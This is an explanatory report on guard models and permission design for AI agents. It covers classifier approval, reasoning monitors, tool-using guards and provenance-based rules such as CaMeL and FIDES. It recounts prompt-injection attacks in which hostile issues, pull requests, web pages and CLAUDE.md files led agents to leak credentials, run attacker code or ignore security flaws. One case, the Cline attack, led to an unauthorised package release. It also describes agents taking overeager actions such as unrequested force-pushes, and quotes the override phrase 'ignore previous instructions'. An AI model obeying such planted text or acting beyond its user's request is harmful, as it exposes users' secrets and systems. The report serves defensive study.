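| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false positives but increases misses. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, it would reduce the number wrongly blocked from about 850 to 40, which matters because a developer could not easily work with an agent that stopped 850 times. However, the share of overeager actions that got through more than doubled.

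The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from few cases. If it means 9 misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's employees supplied both the real traffic and the overeager actions, and their work may differ from other people's.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, an agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, when the user had only asked it to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The classifier had the user's exact words and misjudged what they permitted, so hiding untrusted content doesn't cause this kind of error.

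In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic thinks a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. A version that saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. If the results hold elsewhere, hiding untrusted content protects the classifier without making it less accurate on overeager actions.

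### Whether the guard should read the agent's reasoning

Meta also keeps direct tool outputs away from the model that judges actions, but it lets that model read the agent's reasoning. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source guards, including an experimental one called AlignmentCheck. After each step, AlignmentCheck receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action, and decides whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user didn't set.

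Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that agents often state their intentions. An agent might write that it is transferring money because a website told it to. The transfer alone might look legitimate, but the explanation shows that the request didn't come from the user.

Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning because it could mislead the classifier. An agent might write that the user implicitly approved an action earlier, or that it created the file it is trying to delete, and the classifier might accept the claim. Prompt injection increases this risk because a hostile page can contain instructions for what explanation the agent should give. The attacker's argument can then reach the classifier through the agent's reasoning, even though the classifier never reads the page.

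Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could target both the agent and AlignmentCheck. Besides excluding direct tool outputs, they recommend scanning AlignmentCheck's input with PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that looks for known attack phrasing. An attack paraphrased in ordinary language could pass that scan.

The test of the guards replayed recorded runs of ten language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic agent tasks combined with prompt injections. It counted an attack as prevented if a guard flagged it at any point.

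| Guard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks than PromptGuard 2, but it also interrupted more legitimate work. In a live system, an agent might recover from a false alarm by trying another approach, but the test used recordings, which can't show this. All the attacks followed one template, and the recordings were made before the test, so nobody was trying to make an agent write reasoning that would fool AlignmentCheck. The results therefore provide little evidence about that risk, which is the one that worries Anthropic. They also don't show how much the agent's reasoning helped AlignmentCheck, because the comparison has no version that ran without it.

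The guard's instructions and model also matter. Meta tells AlignmentCheck to assume an action is acceptable when in doubt. Anthropic tells its first stage to assume the action is unacceptable, and relies on the second stage to correct the resulting false alarms. In Meta's tests, small models raised so many false alarms that agents completed far fewer tasks.

A guard that judges actions and a monitor that reads reasoning can work together. Anthropic points out that the guard can catch a model that hides its intentions, and the monitor can catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning doesn't. A designer could let the monitor add blocks but never cancel them, so persuasive text could at most stop the monitor from adding a block.

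Another option is to use the explanation without trusting it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a server compare the agent's claims about an action's effects with facts the server already holds. For example, if an agent claimed that a refund would go to the customer who placed an order, the server could look up the order. This works only for claims the server can verify, and only for actions that pass through it.

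### What a guard misses when it cannot read the content

The main drawback of hiding content from the guard is that it can't check provenance, meaning where the details of an action came from. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't supply an account number, so the agent has to find it with a tool. A guard that sees only the payment request can't determine whether the number came from Alice's record or from a hostile email, and the payment matches the user's request in both cases.

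Anthropic accepts this drawback. If the user never named a particular computing job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a list or made it up. When the risk is high enough, auto mode blocks the action. For example, an agent may ask to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable set from an earlier command's output. The classifier never saw that output, so it can't identify the folder. Auto mode blocks the deletion until the user names the path or the agent writes it out in full. If the agent writes out the path, the classifier can check which folder would be deleted, but it still can't tell why the agent chose it.

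Some designs give the guard provenance information again. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) proposes an auditor that checks, for each part of a pending action, where the value came from, who had the authority to choose it, whether the task calls for it and what effect it would have. To trace a value's origin, the auditor needs evidence about what the agent read, so it loses some of the protection that a guard gets from not having that evidence. The evidence can also be unreliable. As *APEX* points out, a label that marks a value as untrusted has to survive the agent's summarising and rephrasing, and in some designs a model that has read the injection reconstructs the value's history.

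Ordinary software can give the classifier some of the context it lacks without passing on untrusted text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public or contains unsaved work. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

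These facts are more useful to a guard than the agent's account of them, because software checks them at the source. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs its own status check and shows the result to the classifier. The check lists new files even if the repository's settings hide them. Otherwise, whoever wrote the settings could influence what the classifier sees.

A guard can also see an entire command and still be unable to determine what it does. If an agent runs a script that came with a project, the command contains only the script's name. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run such a script, which secretly destroys a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless script.

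Auto mode's design did badly on these tasks, with files harmed in 62.7% of them, but it wrongly blocked only 3.9% of their harmless counterparts. Wu and colleagues used an agent and a classifier model from other companies, so the result reflects the design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

They also gave an approver model of their own different amounts of context:

| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
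|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and a report of observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and a report of observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Seeing the full dialogue, including tool outputs, helped the approver prevent harm, unlike in Anthropic's experiment, but it also made the approver block more harmless work. The dialogue did not necessarily reveal what the tool would do, so the approver became more likely to block dangerous and harmless tools alike.

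Wu and colleagues produced the report of effects by running each command in a container without network access and recording which files it changed and which connections it attempted. If the approver then blocked the command, the system restored the earlier state. The approver did better with the command and this report alone than when it also read the dialogue. On these tasks, the approver needed better evidence about the action, which the dialogue did not provide.

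The report can still include untrusted text from changed files, which an attacker could write for the approver to read. A hostile tool might also behave well until it detects that it is outside the test container. Wu and colleagues identify both risks, but their benchmarks test neither attack. Running the command first also requires a sandbox that can contain it, because leaked data can't be taken back.

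### How an attacker can still influence the guard

A classifier that never reads a web page may still read text that the page's author chose. If a hostile page gets an agent to write certain words into a file or a command, those words become part of a tool call, which the classifier reads. The classifier has to read tool calls because an agent could otherwise write a harmful program to a file and then run it with an innocent-looking command. Anthropic removes the descriptions that agents attach to their tool calls and leaves the part that the computer will execute, but code can still contain comments and names written to persuade a reader.

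Attackers can also exploit delegation between agents. When one agent delegates work to a second, its instructions take the place of the user's message. If a web page has hijacked the first agent, the guard watching the second may mistake the attacker's task for the user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. Another check runs when the second agent finishes, in case it was hijacked while working. This check can add a warning to the results but does not withhold them.

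The classifier can also receive project files, such as CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent that Anthropic includes. This helps when the user wrote the file, but if the project was downloaded from a stranger, the stranger may have written it, and the classifier would then read untrusted content as a description of the user's wishes. Developers can also attach notes for the classifier to a tool's result. A note that states a fact checked by software is reasonably safe, but one that copies the tool's output brings back the text that the design removes.

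Limiting an agent's requests to fixed values can protect the guard if the agent is hijacked. The same limit on the guard's replies protects the agent if the guard is hijacked. In a request to move message 4172 to quarantine, for example, an attacker can choose only the message number. Coding agents benefit least, because much of their usefulness comes from writing arbitrary commands.

### Auto mode becomes the default

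Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in a configuration for health data.

To justify the change, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

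| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Their inattention was still realistic, because Claude Code's actual users approve 97% of requests. The study gives good evidence that auto mode is better than a tired person clicking "approve". It doesn't show whether auto mode would do better or worse if it read untrusted content, because every version in the study treated that content the same way.

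Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode added. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model rather than auto mode.

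Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. He doubted that any version could stop a malicious software package whose installation instructions look routine. In that case the user's request and the command can both seem legitimate, as they do in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

Soon afterwards, as The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts. Rehberger made only 15 attempts, but he designed them for this system, as a determined attacker would. The earlier 0% shows how the models handled a fixed set of attacks, and it can't be used to predict whether a new attack will fail.

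Anthropic told Rehberger that the system was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". Rehberger considers operating-system isolation and egress control the real boundary. Anthropic's documentation similarly distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether a command runs, from isolation, which limits what a running command can reach. But Anthropic treats a sandbox as optional extra protection for auto mode, so someone who accepts the default may be relying on the classifier alone.

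## The case for guards that use tools, and what has gone wrong

A guard cannot always detect harm from the text it receives. An email may contain one polite sentence and a link to a fake login page. Some designers therefore give guards tools to follow links, open other files, run programs or log in to websites. They accept that hostile content may mislead a guard with tools, and they try to limit what the guard can reach.

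### What a guard can learn only by investigating

An attacker who knows that a guard reads only the email can put everything harmful behind a link, where the guard can't see it. Code has the same problem. A proposed change may call a function in a file it doesn't modify, so a reviewer has to open that file to tell whether the call is safe. A shop's website may let one customer see another's orders by changing a number in the web address, and a tester has to log in and try it to find the flaw. A script's name reveals little about what the script does, which is why the approver that Wu and colleagues tested did much better with a report of what each script had done.

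Enforcing business rules can also require investigation. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions against formal policies, points out that a correctly written request may still break the rules. Whether an agent may issue a refund can depend on the state of the order, earlier actions or whether someone has authorised the refund. Checking such a request requires looking up information that the request alone doesn't provide.

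Ordinary software can do many of these lookups and pass the results to the guard. A model needs to control the tool only when each step depends on the result of the last one, as when a link leads to a download page and the download leads to another site. Investigating can also cause harm, because opening an unsubscribe or confirmation link may trigger the action behind it and may show the sender that the address is in use.

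### What tools add in GuardAgent and ShieldAgent

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built GuardAgent, a guard that turns written safety rules into a program and runs it. In one test, a hospital's AI agent answers staff questions from patient databases, and the rules list which databases each type of employee may use. The guard receives the question, the employee's role and a log of the agent's reasoning and actions. It then works in three steps.

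1. A language model writes a plan for the check, using similar past cases as examples.
2. The model turns the plan into code. It may call only functions from a toolbox, such as one that compares the databases the agent used with the permitted ones.
3. A Python interpreter runs the code, and the output decides whether the agent's answer or action goes ahead.

Xiang and colleagues compared this with the same language model judging the log directly, given the same rules and number of examples. They used 316 hospital questions and 200 web tasks. The web tasks had rules such as requiring a driving licence to rent a car.

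| Language model | Hospital, model alone | Hospital, GuardAgent | Web, model alone | Web, GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.1% | 98.4% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 99.1% | 80.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 98.7% | 82.5% | 90.0% |

The percentages are the share of correct verdicts. Code helped because it applied the rules literally. In one case, a nurse asked a question that required a forbidden database, and the model working alone added that database to the nurse's permitted list. On the hospital questions, the stronger models gained little accuracy but gave better explanations. In the cases that broke a rule, GuardAgent caught the violation and named all the forbidden data 97.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4 alone.

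Removing the relevant toolbox functions and the stored examples reduced GPT-4's accuracy on the hospital questions from 98.7% to 90.8%, mainly because some of the code it wrote no longer ran.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a guard for longer policies, such as company handbooks. Before deployment, a language model extracts rules from the policy documents, breaks them into statements that are either true or false, and groups them by the action they concern. When an agent proposes to delete data, for example, the guard retrieves only the rules about deletion.

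It then finds out which statements are true. It can search the record of the agent's session, answer yes-or-no questions about it, send content to a moderation service and run formal verification software. Each rule has a weight learned from examples, so breaking an important rule counts for more than breaking a minor one. From these weights, the guard calculates a probability for taking the action, P(act), and another for not taking it, P(not act). It allows the action only if

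P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε,

where the operator chooses ε. A higher value makes the guard stricter.

Chen and colleagues compared this guard with GPT-4o, which received the whole policy and judged the agent's session directly.

| | GPT-4o alone | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, attacks through the agent's memory | 73.3% | 90.4% |
| Correct verdicts, attacks through web pages | 75.8% | 91.7% |
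| False-positive rate, the same two attacks | 7.6% and 6.6% | 5.6% and 4.0% |
| Time per check | 6 to 7 seconds | 31 to 34 seconds |

ShieldAgent also had learned weights and two small models trained for the job, so the gain does not come from tools alone. It also left many violations in place when it supervised a live agent. On GitLab, a site for managing code, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

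Neither guard follows links or logs in to websites. GuardAgent needs somewhere to run short programs, and ShieldAgent needs the session record and access to a few fixed services. Their results therefore support giving a guard tools for checking evidence, but not passwords or unrestricted network access. The attacks in Chen and colleagues' benchmark targeted the agent being guarded, so they don't show how either guard would handle text written to mislead the guard itself.

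GuardAgent's model reads the agent's log before writing code, and the log may contain untrusted text. An attacker who uses that text to influence the code can have it run in the interpreter's environment, so the interpreter should have no credentials or outbound network access.

### AI web scanners and cross-site request forgery

Companies use web scanners to look for vulnerabilities in their own websites, and these scanners often have to log in. A traditional scanner follows a fixed script, sending requests and checking the responses for known signs of a flaw. PortSwigger explains that such a scanner cannot read a page to work out what it is for. An AI scanner can do this and choose its next test accordingly. It might detect that a shop accepts a single-use discount code twice, which a traditional scanner could easily miss because spotting the flaw depends on understanding that the code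 should work only once.

This ability also makes the AI scanner easier to mislead. It may change its plan because of a customer's comment, which a traditional scanner would only match against patterns.

PortSwigger compares this weakness to cross-site request forgery, an older attack that uses a person's browser. Suppose someone logs in to a bank and then visits a hostile website. The site makes the browser send a request to the bank, and the browser attaches the customer's login cookie. The bank carries out the request because the login is valid, even though the attacker has no access to the account. An attacker can use an AI scanner in the same way. If the scanner is logged in as an administrator, a stranger's comment can cause it to delete a user.

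A common defence against cross-site request forgery would not help much here. Many websites put an unpredictable value in their forms and reject any request without it. The hostile website cannot read the value, so its forged request fails. But a scanner opens the form as a logged-in user and reads the value, so its request would pass.

A misled scanner can also leak what it reads, for instance by copying details from an administrators' page into a public comment. Scanning a copy of the website that contains only invented customers can reduce this risk.

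### Four models misled by what they inspected

Most of the public cases involve GitHub, a website where software projects store and discuss their code. Its GitHub Actions service runs jobs automatically in response to events in a project, such as a stranger posting an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). Some projects use a language model in these jobs to sort issues or review pull requests. A bot that sorts issues does a job similar to a guard's, since it reads strangers' text and returns a judgement on it, though it is not strictly a guard.

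Researchers staged three of the cases below, but the Cline case was a real attack. The access each task needed is a judgement based on the task, and it excludes the API key for the model itself.

| Case | Task | Access the model had | Access the task needed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI triage bot, demonstration (2025) | Sort issues | A Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests | Read one issue and choose a label | Test credentials appeared in the text of an issue |
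| CAI security agent, demonstration (2025) | Test a web server | Command-line access and API keys on the tester's machine | Send requests to that server from an isolated machine | The server received an API key and could have gained control of the machine |
| Claude Code Security Review, demonstration (2026) | Review a pull request | Command-line access and an API key | Read the code and return findings | The reviewer published its own key |
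| Cline triage bot, real attack (2026) | Sort and answer issues | Command-line and web access, an API key, permission to write to issues, and a cache shared with release jobs | Read the issue and code, and propose a label or reply | Someone published an unauthorised release that installed another program |

### Demonstrations by researchers

In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reported a flaw that the security company Aikido had found in projects using AI tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. The projects put strangers' text into a model's prompt and ran the model in a job that held powerful credentials. Daelman wrote that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Aikido, which sells software that detects the flaw, didn't name them, so outsiders cannot easily check how common it was.

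The most detailed example was Google's project for Gemini CLI, a command-line AI agent. Its triage bot could run only commands that printed text or viewed, edited or commented on an issue. A hostile issue could still make the bot publish credentials in the issue's text, because the job held secrets and the bot was allowed to edit issues. Aikido tested this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the project within four days of the report.

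Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub tools normally run only for people who have permission to change the project. Maintainers can turn this protection off so that the tools respond to strangers. When Daelman did this with Anthropic's tool, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This happened even when the prompt contained no outside text, because the model then fetched that text on its own.

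In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested CAI, an open-source agent that looks for security flaws in other people's systems. They had the agent inspect a web server they controlled, whose pages contained instructions for it. They tried 14 attacks ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. In one test, the agent sent its machine's environment variables, including an API key, to the hostile server. In another, the researchers stopped the agent when it was about to give the server control of the tester's machine. CAI already marked web content as data, but the researchers thought the model took those marks as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

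Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of defence: an isolated container, filters on web responses, a block on writing suspicious scripts, and further checks on the agent's input and output. None of the 140 attempts succeeded. But some of the filters look for phrases and encodings that appear in the tested attacks, so this result is weak evidence that the defences would stop new ones. The researchers themselves call the defences fragile because each new model ability may open a way around them.

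In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University described attacks on three AI coding tools. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that one of the tools was Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems. A hostile pull request title could make it run commands, collect credentials and publish them as a security finding. A project's exposure depends on its settings. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* noted that, by default, GitHub does not expose secrets to pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project.

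Anthropic rated the flaw as critical and blocked one command. Guan argued that Anthropic should have allowed only the tools that a security review needs, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, but had not tried to bypass the fix. Google added more instructions to its tool's prompt but left the tool's permissions unchanged.

### The attack on Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a bot that used Claude to answer and sort new issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of what followed.

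The bot's GitHub token could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. The only secret directly available to the bot was its Anthropic API key. But the bot could run any command, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. Its job shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker who controlled the bot could plant altered files in the cache, and the release job would later load them. That job held the tokens for publishing Cline, which worked for ordinary releases as well as nightly ones.

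The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After receiving no useful reply, Khan published the details in *Clinejection* on 9 February, under the name adnanthekhan. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active.

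On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. It was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reported about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, because automated systems also download packages. Rizwan described the harm as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

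The evidence that the attacker came in through the triage bot is strong but circumstantial. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the bot the most obvious route but was not certain. Khan tested only on a copy of the project, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reported that the attacker found Khan's test before Khan published it, then used the bot to steal the credentials. Rizwan describes the same route but does not identify the issue that started the attack.

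### Which measures would have stopped these cases

People who defend tool-using guards can reply that these models had permissions they never needed, and that a designer should remove those permissions and keep the tools. PortSwigger's advice to use test accounts and server-side access checks follows this approach, and Rizwan wrote that any future automation at Cline would be read-only and have no command-line access.

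The table estimates what each measure would have done, based on how the attacks worked.

| Measure | Gemini CLI bot | CAI agent | Claude Code Security Review | Cline bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity with narrow rights | Limits what a thief can do with the tokens | Limits what a thief can do with the keys | Limits what a thief can do with the key | Could confine the harm to nightly releases |
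| Read-only GitHub token | Stops the demonstrated leak | Does not apply | Stops the public comment, but the job's log remains a route | Not enough, because the token already could not change code |
| Short-lived credentials | Gives a thief less time | Gives a thief less time | Gives a thief less time | Stops the 17 February release |
| Server-side access checks | No effect while the token is valid | No effect, because the attacker runs the server | No effect while the key is valid | No effect while the token is valid |
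| No secrets in jobs that outsiders can start | Stops the theft | Stops the theft of keys, but not control of the machine | Stops the theft | Not enough, because of the shared cache |
| No command-line access | Little effect, because the bot had only a few narrow commands | Stops the attack, but also much of the agent's work | Probably stops the theft | Stops the attack at the first step |

Server-side checks do little in these cases because a stolen or misused token is still valid, as the compiler's license was at Tymshare. They are more useful for web scanners. If a scanner uses a test account without administrator rights, the website will reject its requests to delete users, no matter how the scanner was misled. The check only limits a scanner to what its account is allowed to do, so server-side checks and restricted accounts should be used together.

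Separate identities also matter when projects publish software. Cline published its nightly and ordinary releases from the same accounts, and on npm as the same package. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions as a separate package, with a token that worked only for that package. An attacker could still have stolen that token, but could not have used it to update the version most people install.

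After the attack, Cline replaced its permanent npm token with a system that authorises each release from a particular GitHub job. Under this system, a token stolen in early February would have been useless on 17 February. An attacker who controls the release job while it runs might still be able to publish through it, so Cline also stopped using the shared cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

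Keeping secrets out of jobs that strangers can start is the best protection against theft, but many guard models run on another company's servers, and calling them requires an API key. A small separate service can hold that key and forward requests to the model, so that the key never enters the job. The Cline case also shows that removing secrets from a job is not enough if the job can write files that a more privileged job will load. Designers therefore have to check what a job can change for other jobs as well as which secrets it holds.

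### Tests on live GitHub projects

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested several of these measures. They created temporary GitHub projects, ran AI tools from four providers in them and attacked the tools through issues and pull requests. Every provider's tool was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

Many of the attacks used configuration files such as CLAUDE.md. If a stranger's pull request contains one, the reviewer may load it as the project owner's instructions before the review starts. In one test, the file contained an instruction to ignore a certain kind of code because another team would check it. Claude then missed a security flaw that it had found without the file.

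The results for each measure cover nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks.

| Measure | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary tasks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Stop storing the GitHub token with the downloaded code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the model's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, the format of these instruction files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
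| All three of these measures | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three, and review only trusted authors' work | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the reviewer advise but not merge code | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The first measure is a one-line change that had no downside in these tests. GitHub's standard download step writes the job's token into a file beside the code, where a misled model can find it. Restricting tools stopped every credential theft that Isbarov and colleagues tried. Without that restriction, one of these attacks had recovered a Gemini key from another process on the same machine, even though Gemini's software withheld the key from the commands that the model ran.

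Four attacks on the reviewer's judgement still worked after its tools were restricted, as did one that ran up the project's bill for using the model. The attacks on judgement needed no credentials or commands, because they succeeded if the reviewer failed to report the flaw. Preventing the reviewer from merging code limits the harm, because someone else must approve the change. But a person who trusts the mistaken review may still approve the flawed code.

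Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both of the configuration-file attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tried, while both attacks succeeded against the other seven models. Each attack ran only five times, however, so its true success rate against the two resistant models could be as high as 43%.

Simulated tests would have missed many of the problems. Fourteen attacks worked on GitHub, but AgentDojo, the benchmark that Meta used to test its guards, counted 10 of them as failures because its simulated machine had no stored token to steal. AgentDojo was not designed to imitate GitHub, but these results are a good reason to test a guard with the credentials, files and network access it will have in deployment.

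Reviewing only trusted authors' work stopped all nine attacks, since they all came from outsiders. It also left outsiders without an automated review, although a project knows least about their contributions. Requiring a maintainer to approve each review before it runs blocks an attack only if the maintainer withholds approval, and the maintainer also has to decide before the automated reviewer has examined the code.

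## The case for letting fixed rules, not models, grant permissions

In many of the systems described so far, a model's output determines whether an action goes ahead. On a stricter view, a guard model may flag an action as suspicious but must never authorize it. Ordinary code authorizes actions instead, by checking where the data behind an action came from and where it would go. An attacker who fools the guard model still can't take any action that the code refuses.

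### Why a guard's approval is weak evidence

A guard that learns from examples will make some mistakes, and an attacker can search for them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts the chance rises to 95%, and an attacker who learns from each attempt needs fewer.

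*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated such a search. Over six rounds, a language model rewrote injections based on how often earlier versions had worked, without being told which defence was in use. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect prompt injection, had stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. After the rewriting, 28% of attacks succeeded.

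In the December 2025 post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre, David C asks designers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any of its tools, so the worst outcome is the same as giving the attacker direct access to them. Filters do not change that worst case, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked instruction in endless ways. David C therefore prefers limits in ordinary code, which do change it. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. David C also recommends monitoring and techniques that make attacks harder, so the post does not rule out letting a guard grant a permission.

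Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares guard models with web application firewalls, which block website requests that look like known attacks. Such a firewall helps protect an application that nobody can repair properly, but it is at best a safety net. Guard models also need to be fast, so they are often smaller than the model they protect, and an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that only the larger model can solve. The comparison is imperfect because SQL injection can be fixed completely in the application itself, while prompt injection has no complete fix, so AI systems may need their safety net for longer.

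Fixed rules based on wording are no better than a model. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that blocks documents containing phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The filter made no mistakes on the 150 samples the researchers built, but they warn that this does not guarantee robustness. An attacker can use other phrases. Rules based on where data came from are harder to evade, because rewording a stranger's email does not change who sent it.

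### One email request in CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) applies such rules to AI agents. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps hostile text away from the model that has tools. However, that pattern does not check the values the quarantined model extracts from the text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own and receive the document.

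CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that carries out a plan one step at a time. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags, called capabilities, are different from the tickets that Hardy called capabilities.

Willison gives the example of a user who wants to remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting and says that Bob's address is in the latest email.

1. The privileged model reads the request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder. The model does not see the email.
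2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it with its source and permitted readers.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return an email address. The address inherits the email's tags.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function, written in advance, that receives the proposed tool call with its arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny. The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient.
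5. If the address is one that the user's policies already trust, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

If the email contains an instruction to return the attacker's address, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only change the address and cannot add a step to the plan. The policy then blocks the reminder because the recipient is unknown, so the attack fails even though no part of the system recognised it.

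### How FIDES combines labels

CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads anything. Microsoft's FIDES chooses one action at a time, and uses labels to work out which actions are still safe. Each piece of data has two labels:

- Integrity is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted).
- Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data.

When an agent derives something from two pieces of data, FIDES combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

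(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i is the integrity label and R is the set of readers. T ⊔ T is T, and every other combination is U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules that use these labels. The trusted-action rule allows an action only if the decision to take it and any arguments that need to be trusted, such as the recipient, have the label T. The permitted-flow rule allows an agent to send data only if every recipient is among the data's readers. A consequential action, such as a payment, must satisfy the trusted-action rule, while sending data must satisfy at least one of the two.

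Suppose an agent summarises a project note together with an email from Dan, an outside contractor. The note is trusted, and Ana, Ben and Chloe may read it. The email is untrusted, and Ben, Chloe and Dan may read it. The summary's label is

(T, {Ana, Ben, Chloe}) ⊔ (U, {Ben, Chloe, Dan}) = (U, {Ben, Chloe}).

If the agent has read both texts directly, its next decisions also have the integrity label U.

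| Next action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to Chloe | Allowed | Chloe may read both sources |
| Send the summary to Dan | Refused | Dan may not read the note |
| Pay an invoice | Refused | Untrusted text may have influenced the decision |

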